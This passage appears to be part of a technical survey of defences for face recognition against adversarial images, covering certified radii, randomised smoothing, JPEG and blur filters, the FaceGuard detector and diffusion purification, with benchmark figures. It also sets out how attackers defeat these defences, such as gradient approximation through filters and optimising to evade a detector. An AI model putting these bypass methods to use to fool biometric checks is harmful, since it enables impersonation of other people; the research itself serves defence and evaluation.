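The two published thresholds also allow a rough estimate of the protection a typical pair could have. If the scores are roughly normal, impostor pairs average a cosine of about 0.07 and genuine pairs about 0.33. The genuine average corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees, roughly six degrees inside the strict threshold of 77. The formula above would then give an average genuine pair a radius against dodging of about 11% of the embedding's length, and an average impostor pair a radius against impersonation of about 17%.

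With a length of 27, the limit in the invented example, those radii would rule out dodging with changes of up to about four pixel steps and impersonation with changes of up to about six. The real lengths may be much smaller. The 16% of genuine pairs that fail without an attack have no protection against dodging.

These figures are not directly comparable with the median of ten pixel steps that Yang and colleagues measured for adversarially trained ArcFace, because that median is an upper limit on the network's resistance and a certified radius is a lower limit. The smallest attack that works may be considerably larger than the certified radius.

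### Attacks outside the radius

The proof does not cover changes larger than the radius, and in tests with such changes the network was easier to attack than the RobFR networks. The conventional black-box attack, which estimates gradients from match scores, succeeded in 25.53% of impersonation attempts, compared with less than 4% on the adversarially trained networks. The altered images differed from the originals by an average of 6.71 in the $\ell_2$ norm, which Kim and colleagues consider well above the typical bounds for adversarial examples. However, if spread evenly over a 112 by 112 crop with values from 0 to 1, that difference would be only about nine of the 255 steps in each color value. A white-box attacker could probably succeed more often with changes of the same size.

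Brau and colleagues explain that this can happen because being hard to fool and being able to prove it are separate properties. A network can resist strong attacks without providing any proof, or provide a proof for every image but only within small radii.

Visible changes to a face fall far outside the radius. An eyeglass frame that covers 6.5% of the crop and changes those pixel values by half the brightness range produces a total change of about 25, several times the largest radius in the example above. The proof also covers only the aligned crop, not the uploaded photograph. An attacker who misleads the face detector could shift the whole crop by a few pixels, which can change many pixel values.

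The clearest case is the attack that builds a new face from match scores. It had failed on all the RobFR networks, but at a FAR of 0.1% it worked on the network with the guarantee in 76% to 91% of cases, depending on which attribute the attacker chose for the new face.

This doesn't contradict the proof, because the generated face is a different picture, not a slightly altered version of one the system would have rejected. The Lipschitz condition allows its embedding to lie close to the victim's. The guarantee can even help the attacker, because a certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. Once the system has accepted a generated face, noise within the certified radius won't reverse that decision.

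Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the match scores, which are too unusual in the RobFR networks for the attack's method to work. Here the strict threshold of 0.231 is almost the same as in ordinary networks, so the scores probably follow a similar pattern. The attacker could then use them to mix the new face in the right proportions. When the attacker ignored the scores and relied on his own network, the success rate fell to between 12% and 39%.

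Generated faces require a defense other than a certified radius. Kim and colleagues suggest adding noise to the scores that the system returns, though this reduces accuracy. They also trained a prototype, which has no guarantee, using a loss that pulls photographs of the same person closer together. This lets the system use a threshold of 0.3 or higher, whereas raising the threshold of an already trained network would refuse too many genuine users. On LFW, generated faces matched the victim in 3% to 16% of cases with the prototype, compared with 97% or more with two ordinary networks.

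### Randomised smoothing

It is also possible to give an existing network a known constant without restricting its layers. Randomised smoothing replaces the embedding of a photograph with the average embedding of many noisy copies:

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\,[f(x+\varepsilon)] .$$

Two nearly identical photographs produce nearly the same noisy copies, so the average embeddings of those copies can't be far apart. If the original embeddings have length one, the Lipschitz constant of $g$ is at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, or about $0.8/\sigma$, however large the original network's own constant is.

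More noise gives a larger radius but does more damage to the photograph. With $\sigma=0.25$ the constant is 3.2, so a distance of 0.35 from the threshold gives a radius of only 0.11. Yet noise of that strength typically changes each pixel value by around 64 out of 255, and the network would have to recognise people despite it.

*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) derives a guarantee of this kind for classifying images from a few examples per class. The closest biometric application, *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (2024), is to voices. Neither paper shows how many genuine users a smoothed face network would accept at a strict threshold.

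Running time is also an obstacle. A system can't compute the average exactly, so it estimates it from a sample of noisy copies, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. With a thousand copies, each photograph needs a thousand passes through the network instead of one. A border gate with a powerful server might manage that, but a phone would struggle to unlock quickly.

A guarantee can also cover changes other than pixel noise. Pérez and colleagues combined their StyleGAN edits with a certification technique to guarantee robustness to changes in attributes such as age or pose. The guarantee covers only faces that the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply to an attacker wearing a patterned mask.

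## Image filters such as JPEG compression and blurring

Filters need no training, whereas the defences described so far require training a network, which can take days. The system compresses, blurs or shifts each photograph before computing its embedding, in the hope of disrupting the attack while keeping the face recognisable. In the RobFR benchmark and in a 2026 master's thesis from the University of Turku, filters lowered clean accuracy by at most one percentage point. They gave partial protection in the thesis, where the attacker did not know about them. In RobFR, the strongest attack defeated a system with JPEG compression as easily as one with no filter. Neither test measured how many genuine users a filtered system would refuse at a low FAR.

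### What each filter removes

According to *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), JPEG compression separates brightness from colour and stores the colour at a lower resolution. It then cuts the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and describes each as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. Finally, it divides the strength of each pattern by a constant and rounds the result to a whole number.

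The rounding removes much of the attack. At quality 50, the usual table for brightness divides the coarsest patterns by 10 to 16 and the finest by about 100. Suppose an attacker changes every pixel by up to 1.3 steps out of 255, the largest budget in the Turku thesis. Over a block of 64 pixels, the change has a length of at most $1.3\times\sqrt{64}=10.4$. The transform preserves length, so no pattern's strength can change by more than that. A fine pattern with a strength near zero would have to reach about 50 to avoid being rounded back to zero, so the attacker's contribution to it disappears. But a coarse pattern is never more than about 8 from a rounding boundary, so an attack on coarse patterns can get through. Rounding also removes pores, fine hairs and faint wrinkles, and the lower colour resolution softens the edges of the lips and irises.

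Bit-depth reduction limits each pixel to fewer brightness levels. Four bits leave 16 levels, about 17 of the original steps apart, so most changes of 1.3 steps vanish. However, about one pixel in 13 is close enough to a boundary to cross it and jump the full 17 steps. The average change is therefore still 1.3 steps in the attacker's chosen direction. In Goodfellow and colleagues' dot-product argument, many small shifts add up to a large effect, so this filter removes less of the attack than it seems to. It also turns the soft shading of cheeks and noses into flat bands.

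Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. With a radius of one pixel, a pattern that changes sign at every pixel almost disappears, while one that repeats every eight pixels keeps about three-quarters of its strength. The blur also softens eyelashes and eyelid outlines.

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window around it, usually 3 by 3 pixels. It removes isolated altered pixels and keeps strong edges sharper than a blur does. But it removes any line one pixel wide, such as a fine wrinkle, because the line fills only three of the nine pixels in the window. It does not remove a smooth change that shifts all nine values equally.

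Random resizing and padding slightly resizes the face and places it at a random position in a larger frame, which removes little detail. It works because an attack is tuned to exact pixel positions, which the filter shifts. Genuine users may lose some accuracy because their faces are no longer in the standard position the network was trained on.

### RobFR's filter results

Yang and colleagues tested three filters in front of an ordinary network that their paper doesn't name. It is probably the 50-layer softmax network in the results table of *Face Robustness Benchmark*, the project's code page, since the filters are listed directly below that network and two of them have the same clean accuracy as it does. Using ordinary ArcFace as the baseline instead would lead to the same conclusions.

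The table gives the median size of the smallest successful change, in pixel steps. The figures for BIM, the 20-step attack, are limits on the change to each pixel. Those for the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) are root-mean-square changes.

| Filter | Clean accuracy on LFW | BIM, dodging | BIM, impersonation | C&W, dodging | C&W, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (probable baseline) | 99.6% | 1.66 | 1.41 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
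| JPEG | 99.6% | 2.77 | 2.23 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 99.6% | 2.00 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.56 | 4.77 | 1.86 | 2.02 |

JPEG compression raised the change needed for dodging with BIM by two-thirds but gave no protection against C&W. Bit-depth reduction also did little against C&W, and it made impersonation with BIM slightly easier.

Yang and colleagues also ran BIM with a limit on the root-mean-square change, which allows a direct comparison with C&W. For dodging on the unfiltered network, the two attacks needed similar changes, 0.84 for BIM and 0.78 for C&W. With JPEG, BIM needed 1.36 and C&W only 0.75. Small changes could therefore still fool the network with JPEG, but BIM failed to find them, which suggests that the filter mostly made the attacker's search harder.

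A likely reason is the rounding in JPEG and bit-depth reduction. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show the attacker how to change the image. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (2018), which tested filters on object photographs, attributed the strength of its best filters to this kind of obstacle and to randomness. But attackers can get around the obstacle with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the real filter on the image, then compute the gradient as if the filter were a smooth function or had done nothing. In tests with adversarial patches, *Local Gradients Smoothing* found that JPEG protected much less well against BPDA.

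Yang and colleagues classed their filter tests as white-box but did not explain how the attacks handled the filters, so it is unclear whether the attacks were properly adaptive.

Random resizing and padding appears to offer a good trade-off between protection and accuracy. Its C&W figure for dodging, 1.86, matches that of adversarially trained ArcFace, and its clean accuracy is nearly 12 points higher. But BIM needed less than half as much change to fool it as to fool adversarially trained ArcFace. An attacker who knows about the randomness can also average the gradient over many random sizes and positions to look for a change that works on most of them. Unless RobFR's attacks did this, the filter probably protects less than the table indicates.

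### The University of Turku thesis

In the master's thesis *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack* (June 2026), Mahmoudifar tested four filters with an InceptionResnetV1 face network trained on VGGFace2, using crops of 160 by 160 pixels. The match threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.227, which made false accepts and false refusals about equally common on a separate set of people.

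On 3,789 unattacked test pairs, the system without a filter had a TAR of 91.7% and a FAR of 8.3%. At a FAR of 1%, its TAR was 82.1%. The thesis gives no result for a filtered system at a FAR of 1% or lower.

The filter tests used 200 genuine and 200 impostor pairs, all of which the unfiltered system had classified correctly. Its clean accuracy was therefore 100% by design, and a filter could only lower it. The attacker knew the network but not the filter, and changed one photograph in each pair by up to about 1.3 pixel steps. The system then filtered both photographs.

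| Filter | Clean accuracy | Genuine pairs refused | Impostor pairs accepted | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 44.3% | 34.0% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 99.5% | 0 of 200 | 2 of 200 | 66.5% | 59.3% |
| Gaussian blur, radius 1 | 99.0% | 1 of 200 | 3 of 200 | 64.5% | 55.5% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 | 99.75% | 0 of 200 | 1 of 200 | 59.3% | 50.8% |
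| Bit-depth reduction, 4 bits | 99.0% | 2 of 200 | 2 of 200 | 58.3% | 51.8% |

Mahmoudifar concluded that JPEG at quality 50 gave the best overall balance. It performed best against both attacks, although its lead over Gaussian blur under PGD was only 15 pairs out of 400. Even with JPEG, PGD caused the system to misjudge about 40% of pairs. The changes to the images were too small to notice, and the attacker had not accounted for compression.

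The clean results differ by at most three pairs, which is too few to rank the filters. They also don't prove that JPEG is harmless to genuine users. If the true refusal rate were 1.5%, a sample of 200 pairs would still show no refusals about one time in twenty.

Eight of the eleven clean errors were false accepts. The thesis kept the same threshold throughout, so raising it to restore the original FAR could cause some genuine users to be rejected. The average scores hardly changed, however. With JPEG, the genuine average fell from 0.607 to 0.604 and the impostor average rose from −0.009 to −0.005. Shifts this small should cause few genuine users to be rejected, unless the filter harms some photographs much more than others.

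Mahmoudifar warns that these tests provide little evidence about attackers who know about the filter. *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that repeatedly shrinks and re-enlarges the altered face, leaving a smoother change that survives JPEG compression better.

### Ordinary cropping and resizing

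Even a system without a filter crops and resizes every uploaded photograph. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this disrupts dodging attacks on ArcFace. Croft and colleagues altered 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities, using seven face detectors and four resizing methods. The attacker knew the network but not which detector or resizing method the system used. They set a separate threshold for each system, at a false acceptance rate of 5%.

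When the attacker and the system used the same face detector, at least 99% of attacks succeeded. When the attacker used the CenterFace detector and the system used one from the OpenCV library, the success rate of one attack fell to 22%. The two detectors crop faces differently, so the attack no longer lines up with the crop the network receives. Switching between detectors with similar crops made almost no difference, and neither did changing the resizing method.

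A large recovery in the match score did not always stop the attack. For one attack built with the detector MTCNN, the average similarity between the altered and unaltered photographs rose from −0.58 to 0.39 when the system used the detector OpenCV instead, and to 0.56 when it used Dlib. But the attack still succeeded 66% of the time against OpenCV and 96% against Dlib, probably because Dlib's crops needed a much higher threshold to keep the FAR at 5%. Croft and colleagues don't report each system's TAR on unaltered photographs, so some of those successes may be genuine pairs that would have failed to match without an attack.

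Attackers can adapt, as they can with the filters. The same attack's success rate against OpenCV rose from 66% to 90% when Croft and colleagues optimised it over several detectors and resizing methods at once.

RobFR and the Turku thesis both applied their attacks to faces that had already been cropped. An attacker who can only alter the photograph before uploading it may therefore succeed less often than those results suggest, unless they account for the cropping.

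### Compression at strict thresholds

Research on storing faces in very small files gives a better idea of how many genuine users compression can exclude. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, Hurtik and Sochor (2026) compressed face crops to 1,024 or 512 bytes, small enough for a barcode on a travel document. This is much harsher than JPEG at quality 50. At 512 bytes and a FAR of 0.01%, face recognition rejected between 28% and 98% of genuine pairs with JPEG and three newer formats, and 6% with WebP.

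Hurtik and Sochor also tested compression against attackers who had no access to the network. Formats that were better at removing attacks tended to preserve identity less well. At 1,024 bytes, JPEG 2000 removed attacks most effectively, but it caused about 38% of genuine pairs in a collection of portraits to be refused. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) likewise say in *Iterative Window Mean Filter* that earlier defences based on blurring or distorting the image often reduce accuracy on genuine photographs.

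Good photographs withstand compression better than poor ones. In *Optimizing Image Preparation and Compression for Face Recognition within 1024 Bytes* (2026), none of the compression methods caused any refusals at a false accept rate (FAR) of 0.1%, so that setting was too lax to distinguish between them. At a FAR of 0.01%, compression generally increased refusals on a set that included poor photographs.

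Strong compression also affects impostor scores, and it affects some groups more than others. *Does lossy image compression affect racial bias within face recognition?* (2022) found that false matches increased as JPEG quality fell from 95 to 5, with no noticeable effect at 95. For networks trained on uncompressed photographs, the increase was considerably larger for people with darker skin. An operator who adds a strong JPEG filter would therefore need to check the FAR separately for each group. Storing colour at full resolution reduced false matches in every group, so a JPEG filter could avoid reducing colour resolution.

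## FaceGuard, which purifies only suspicious images

FaceGuard checks whether a photograph looks attacked and cleans it only if it does, whereas JPEG compression and blurring change every photograph, though very few have been attacked. Debayan Deb, Xiaoming Liu and Anil Jain of Michigan State University published *FaceGuard* in November 2020 and revised it in April 2021. In their test on LFW, ArcFace accepted 99.82% of genuine pairs at a FAR of 0.1% without a defence, and 99.81% with FaceGuard. Under six dodging attacks, FaceGuard raised the TAR from 34.27% to 77.46%. The attackers in that test did not know about FaceGuard, and later studies don't appear to have tested it against attackers who do.

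### Three networks trained together

Most detectors learn from examples of known attacks and tend to miss others. Deb and colleagues trained an ordinary detector on three attacks that use the network's gradient: FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that flips a decision. The detector classified 92% to 95% of faces correctly when tested on these same kinds of attack. It did no better than guessing on two other kinds, one that warps the shape of the face and one that edits its attributes.

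FaceGuard uses a generator network to produce new attacks throughout training, instead of using a fixed collection. Meanwhile, a detector learns to recognize the attacks and a purifier learns to remove them.

The generator $G$ takes a clean photograph $x$ and a list $z$ of 128 random numbers, and outputs a perturbation. The attacked image is $x'=x+G(x,z)$. With $F$ for a face network's embedding, the generator learns to minimise

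$$L_G=10\cos\big(F(x),F(x')\big)+\max\big(\epsilon,\|G(x,z)\|_2\big)-\frac{\|G(x,z_1)-G(x,z_2)\|_1}{\|z_1-z_2\|_1}+L_{\text{GAN}} .$$

The first term moves the attacked face's embedding away from the original's, as in a dodging attack. The second penalises perturbations larger than $\epsilon$. The third rewards the generator for producing different perturbations of the same photograph from different random numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The last term keeps the attacked faces looking natural. It comes from a helper network, the discriminator, which learns to tell attacked images from real ones while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real.

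The detector $D$ is a small network with four convolutional layers, trained to score clean photographs near 0 and the generator's attacks near 1. The discriminator does almost the same task, but the generator is not trained to fool the detector. When Deb and colleagues used one network for both tasks, its accuracy fell to 50%.

When FaceGuard's detector was trained after the generator, it scored 52.01% against AdvFaces, an attack that mainly alters the eyes, nose and mouth. Training both together raised this to 99.84%, probably because the detector then trains on the generator's attacks at every stage of their development.

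The purifier $P$ estimates the perturbation and subtracts it, so the cleaned image is $x_{\text{pur}}=x'-P(x')$. Its loss is

$$L_P=-10\cos\big(F(x),F(x_{\text{pur}})\big)+\|x_{\text{pur}}-x\|_1+\|P(x')\|_2+\log D(x_{\text{pur}}) .$$

The first term moves the cleaned face's embedding towards that of the original photograph. The next two keep the cleaned image close to the original photograph and the correction small. The last trains the purifier to produce images that the detector classifies as clean.

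All of this training used CASIA-WebFace, with FaceNet as the face network $F$. The test used a different network, ArcFace. A company could therefore put FaceGuard in front of its existing face network without retraining either.

### From upload to match

FaceGuard uses the generator only during training. After that, the detector scores each uploaded photograph. If the score is below 0.5, the photograph goes straight to ArcFace. Otherwise FaceGuard cleans the photograph with the purifier rather than rejecting it, and ArcFace compares the cleaned version.

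The detector takes 1.41 milliseconds per image on a graphics card, according to *Unified Detection of Digital and Physical Face Attacks* (2021). This is the only delay for most genuine users.

### The purifiers that came before it

Deb and colleagues compared FaceGuard with five earlier purifiers, all of which process every photograph.

MagNet (2017) is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. Because it was trained only on clean images, it rebuilds ordinary features much better than perturbations, but it also loses some of the person's fine detail.

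Defense-GAN (2018) uses a generator that turns random codes into images. For each upload, it searches for the code that gives the closest image and passes that image on in place of the upload. The generator has not learned to produce perturbations, but it may not be able to reproduce a given person's face either. Zhou, Liang and Chen, in *Manifold Projection for Adversarial Defense on Face Recognition*, found that the faces it rebuilt had lost their identity completely.

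Their own purifier, A-VAE (2020), keeps more of the original. It shrinks the photograph to 32 by 32 pixels, which weakens the perturbation, and a variational autoencoder then generates 1,000 possible faces with different details. The system keeps the face whose pixels are closest to the upload. Zhou and colleagues left out the usual autoencoder loss, which minimises pixel differences between input and output, because it would teach the network to copy perturbations. They also tried larger inputs, which preserved the person better but left more of the attack in place.

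NRP (2020) is the closest to FaceGuard. *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* describes it as adversarial training in the input space. NRP generates its own attacks without labels, and its purifier learns to undo them. The fifth method, Feature Distillation (2019), is a version of JPEG compression adjusted to suit neural networks.

### The test on LFW

The test used the 9,164 photographs in LFW that show someone who appears at least twice. They form 484,514 genuine pairs, counting each pair in both orders because either photograph can be the attacked one. Deb and colleagues set ArcFace's match threshold to a cosine of 0.36, for a FAR of 0.1%. They attacked one photograph in each pair in six ways, which gave about three million attacked pairs.

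| Defence | Type | Clean TAR | TAR under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.82% | 34.27% |
| Adversarial training | Retrained network | 96.42% | 11.23% |
| Rob-GAN | Retrained network | 91.35% | 13.89% |
| Feature Denoising | Retrained network | 87.61% | 17.97% |
| L2L | Retrained network | 96.89% | 16.76% |
| MagNet | Purifies every image | 94.47% | 38.32% |
| Defense-GAN | Purifies every image | 96.78% | 39.21% |
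| Feature Distillation | Purifies every image | 94.64% | 41.77% |
| NRP | Purifies every image | 97.54% | 61.44% |
| A-VAE | Purifies every image | 93.71% | 51.99% |
| FaceGuard | Purifies flagged images | 99.81% | 77.46% |

FaceGuard has the best result in both columns. It refused about 50 more clean pairs than the undefended system, out of nearly half a million. NRP, the best of the earlier purifiers on clean photographs, refused about 11,000 more.

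The attacked column averages over attacks of very different strength. Without a defence, ArcFace accepted 0.17% of genuine pairs under AdvFaces and 4.91% under PGD, but 68.03% under the warping attack and 70.05% under the attribute edits. The paper does not break down FaceGuard's 77.46% by attack, but the average implies substantial protection against the strong attacks too. If FaceGuard fully undid the two weakest attacks, the TAR under the other four must have averaged about 66%, and if it made no difference to those two, about 82%.

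Some of the figures for rival methods look doubtful. Defense-GAN's clean TAR of 96.78% is hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' finding that the faces it produces lose their identity, so the two teams probably ran it differently. The results for the retrained networks are also odd, because all four did worse under attack than ArcFace with no defence.

LFW is very unbalanced. It has 530 photographs of George W. Bush, which make 280,370 of the 484,514 pairs, or 58%. The TAR therefore mostly measures how well the system recognizes one man. Hundreds of people in LFW have only two photographs each, and the system could refuse all of them without lowering the TAR by even one percentage point.

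### Why checking first costs so little

Let $q$ be the share of clean photographs that the detector flags. Then, roughly,

$$\text{TAR}=(1-q)\,\text{TAR}_{\text{direct}}+q\,\text{TAR}_{\text{purified}} .$$

The detector flagged 28 of the 9,164 real photographs, so $q$ is about 0.3%. Even if the purifier had made every flagged photograph unrecognisable, the TAR would have fallen only from 99.82% to about 99.5%.

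The quality of the purifier therefore hardly matters to genuine users. A-VAE has a TAR of 93.71% on purified photographs. If it replaced FaceGuard's purifier behind the same detector, and flagged photographs were no harder to match than others, the formula would give an overall TAR of 99.80%, practically the same as FaceGuard's. Most of FaceGuard's advantage on clean photographs must come from the detector, and the older purifiers could probably have had the same advantage if paired with it. Deb and colleagues did not test that combination, and they do not report the TAR when FaceGuard's own purifier cleans every photograph.

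Cleaning the flagged photographs is also better for genuine users than rejecting the photographs. Rejection would have refused all the users behind those 28 photographs, a loss of about 0.3 percentage points, compared with a measured loss of 0.01 points with cleaning.

### Who gets flagged

The real photographs that the detector wrongly flagged often showed faces in extreme poses. Such photographs are already among the hardest to match, and the purifier may make them harder still. The same people could also be affected repeatedly. If a gate's camera is mounted too high for a wheelchair user, it would photograph that person at a steep angle on every visit, and the detector could flag them each time, while most other travellers would never be flagged. The paper doesn't report how many of the 28 photographs still matched after purification.

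The detector may wrongly flag more people in other collections than in LFW. Its average accuracy was 99.81% on LFW, 99.35% on FFHQ, a set of high-quality portraits, and 98.73% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Each test had as many attacked faces as real ones, so if every error was a false alarm, the detector flagged 1.3% of real photographs in FFHQ and 2.5% in CelebA. The true rates can't be higher than these, but they may be close, since false alarms caused most of the errors on LFW. With a purifier as damaging as A-VAE, flagging 2.5% of photographs would lower TAR by about 0.15 percentage points, far less than purifying everything would.

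### FaceNet with and without adversarial training

Deb and colleagues avoided retraining the face network because they expected it to hurt genuine users, and they ran a small experiment to check. They trained two copies of FaceNet on CASIA-WebFace, one normally and one on FGSM attacks with a budget of 8/256. Accuracy on LFW was 99.13% for the normally trained copy and 98.27% for the copy trained on attacks.

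RobFR compared networks with different training sets, but here the architecture and photographs were the same, so the difference is much easier to attribute to the attacks. It is also much smaller than in RobFR, partly because single-step FGSM training is milder than RobFR's nine-step PGD. The error rate still doubled, from 0.87% to 1.73%. Under the equal-width normal model, those error rates correspond to TARs of about 95% and 87% at a FAR of 0.1%, though the real loss may be smaller because the model tends to underestimate TAR.

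Deb and colleagues did not report how well this retrained copy of FaceNet withstood attacks.

### Only dodging, and a fixed threshold

All six attacks were dodging attacks, so the test does not show how well FaceGuard would work against someone trying to get into another person's bank account. It might do reasonably well, because the purifier is trained to restore a photograph's original embedding, which would move an impersonator back towards their own identity. But the generator never produces impersonation attacks, and the detector might not recognise them.

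Testing only dodging can also understate the benefit of adversarial training. Zhou and colleagues tested a network trained on FGSM attacks with a budget of 8/255, at a threshold chosen for a FAR of 1%. Under an FGSM attack of the same size, the network accepted 17.7% of genuine pairs, slightly fewer than the 19.0% for an ordinary network. Against impersonation, however, the training raised the share of impostor pairs correctly rejected from 30.0% to 73.7%. If the adversarial training in the FaceGuard comparison behaved similarly, the test missed its main benefit.

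Deb and colleagues kept the match threshold fixed when they tested real and attacked photographs. This should make little difference to FaceGuard's clean result, since about 99.7% of clean photographs reach ArcFace unchanged. It matters more for purifiers that alter every photograph. In Zhou and colleagues' test, A-VAE lowered the share of clean genuine pairs accepted from 99.2% to 92.7%, but the share of impostor pairs accepted also fell, from 0.8% to zero. Resetting the threshold to restore the original FAR would have recovered some of the rejected genuine pairs. If the same happened in the FaceGuard comparison, the table overstates how often the older purifiers cause genuine users to be rejected.

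### Attackers who know about the detector

The FaceGuard test was gray-box because its attacks targeted only ArcFace. The detector missed 46 of the 54,984 attacked faces, 44 from the warping attack and two from AdvFaces.

An attacker who knew about FaceGuard would try to fool both networks at once:

$$\min_{x'}\ \cos\big(F(x'),F(x^r)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(x')<0.5,\ \ \|x'-x\|\le\epsilon ,$$

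where $x^r$ is the stored photograph of the same person. The detector is a small network with no random steps, so its gradient is easy to compute. If the attack succeeds, the photograph skips the purifier and reaches an ArcFace network with no protection. Suppose such attacks got past the detector half the time and were otherwise as strong as the ones in the test. The TAR would fall from 77.46% to about 56%. The extra constraint might weaken the attacks, but nobody knows by how much.

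The attacker could also let the image be flagged and look for a perturbation that still works after the purifier subtracts its correction. Deb and colleagues found that large perturbations are easy to detect but harder to clean, while small ones are harder to detect but do less damage. The purifier also worked less well on faint changes spread over the whole face than on local ones. An attacker could use these results to choose where to start.

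In FaceGuard's own experiments, when a single network acted as both discriminator and detector, the generator trained directly against it, and the network's accuracy fell to chance. This shows that the detector's high accuracy depended on the generator not being trained to fool it, although such training differs from an attack on a finished detector because both networks keep changing. Kilany and Mahfouz note that researchers have bypassed many detectors of this general kind, and that defences like FaceGuard rely heavily on modelling a wide enough range of attacks.

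Adaptive attacks have badly weakened at least one older purifier, MagNet. *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition* (2022) tested it with ArcFace on LFW, covering both dodging and impersonation. The paper reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false refusals are equally common. Under FGSM, MagNet reduced this rate from 41.97% to 7.84% when the attacker did not know about it, but only to 41.64% when the attacker did. MagNet also raised the equal error rate on clean photographs from 0.44% to 1.52%, making recognition less accurate for genuine users even without an attack.

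The same paper tested Zhong and Deng's MTER. Under a PGD attack, the retrained network had an equal error rate of 98.08%, hardly better than ordinary ArcFace's 99.71%. This supports the suspicion that MTER looked stronger than it was in its original tests because the attacks were short.

A-VAE held up better in a white-box test by Zhou and colleagues, who used BPDA to get around the steps that have no gradient. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, the system accepted no genuine pairs without a defence, 69.7% with A-VAE when the attacker did not know about it, and 55.7% when the attacker did. But Zhou and colleagues were testing their own defence, and developers rarely attack their own work as hard as an outsider would.

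Nobody seems to have tested FaceGuard this way, not even its developers. In 2024, Wang and colleagues designed adaptive attacks for several face purifiers, including DiffPure, but they do not name FaceGuard among them. *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compared eight earlier defences on LFW, but FaceGuard was not one of them. *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* (2023) warns that newer attacks built with generative networks, such as ones that add make-up, get past existing detectors, but it does not test FaceGuard's detector.

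*Unified Detection of Digital and Physical Face Attacks*, the closest thing to a follow-up, tested FaceGuard's detector on 25 kinds of attack, with its threshold set to flag 0.2% of real faces. The detector caught 99.91% of adversarial faces, but these came from the same six attacks as before. It caught only 22.28% of digital manipulations, such as face swaps and wholly synthetic faces, and 0.58% of physical disguises and fakes, such as masks. Retraining it on all 25 kinds raised those figures only to 41.56% and 4.35%. FaceGuard would therefore pass most such images to the face network without cleaning them.

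## Diffusion purification: DiffPure and IWMF-Diff

FaceGuard's purifier was trained on attacks that its own generator produced, so it may miss unfamiliar kinds of attack. A diffusion purifier, which is trained without attacks, covers the photograph and any attack in it with random noise, then reconstructs a face from what is still visible. DiffPure (2022) is the best-known purifier of this type. IWMF-Diff (2024), designed for face recognition, blurs the photograph first. In a test on LFW, both stopped most impersonation attacks aimed at the unprotected network, at thresholds where they refused 3% to 5% of genuine pairs. When the attacker accounted for the purifier, impersonation succeeded 99.4% of the time against DiffPure and 77.4% against IWMF-Diff.

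### Adding noise and taking it away again

A diffusion model is an image generator made by adding noise to real photographs and training a network to estimate that noise. The trained network can then turn a noisy picture into a clean one in many small steps. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used an existing diffusion model as a defence, without retraining the network it protected.

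DiffPure first mixes the uploaded photograph $x_a$ with noise:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;z .$$

Here $z$ holds an independent standard normal value for every pixel value. The time $t^*$ runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (nothing but noise), and $\alpha$ falls from 1 to almost 0 along the way, at a rate set by the noise schedule. The usual schedule, which Lee and Kim (2023) also used in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, has 1,000 steps, and the noise variance added at each step rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. At $t^*=0.1$, or 100 steps, $\alpha$ is 0.896, so the photograph keeps 95% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so relative to the faded photograph, this standard deviation is about 43/255 of the full pixel range. An attack with a budget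 of 8/255 can change each pixel value by at most about a fifth of that.

DiffPure then runs the diffusion model backwards from $t^*$ to 0. With a small time step $\Delta$, each update is

$$x\leftarrow x+\tfrac12\beta(t)\,\big[x+2s_\theta(x,t)\big]\Delta+\sqrt{\beta(t)\Delta}\;z' ,$$

where $\beta(t)$ is the rate at which the schedule adds noise, $z'$ is fresh noise and $s_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the direction in which the picture becomes more plausible. Nie and colleagues used $\Delta=0.001$, so $t^*=0.1$ takes 100 updates. The recognition network receives the final picture. Because of the random terms, two runs on the same photograph produce slightly different faces.

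Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images become harder to tell apart as the noise grows. The proof does not establish how close they are at any given $t^*$, so researchers still have to choose the amount of noise by experiment.

### What the noise removes

To check their gradients, Nie and colleagues worked through a case simple enough to solve exactly, with a single number that follows a normal distribution. The same case shows what purification does to a face. Suppose that some feature has a standard deviation of $s$ between people. On average, the purified value then keeps only a fraction

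$$k=\frac{s^2\alpha}{s^2\alpha+1-\alpha}$$

of its distance from the average face. The rest of the distance disappears, whether it came from the person or from the attacker.

The table applies this to three invented features. A pore makes one pixel differ between people by about 13 steps out of 255 ($s=0.1$), and the edge of a lip makes one differ by about 64 steps ($s=0.5$). An eyeglass frame changes a hundred pixels together by 64 steps each. The changes add up while the noise partly cancels, so the frame counts as a single feature with $s=5$.

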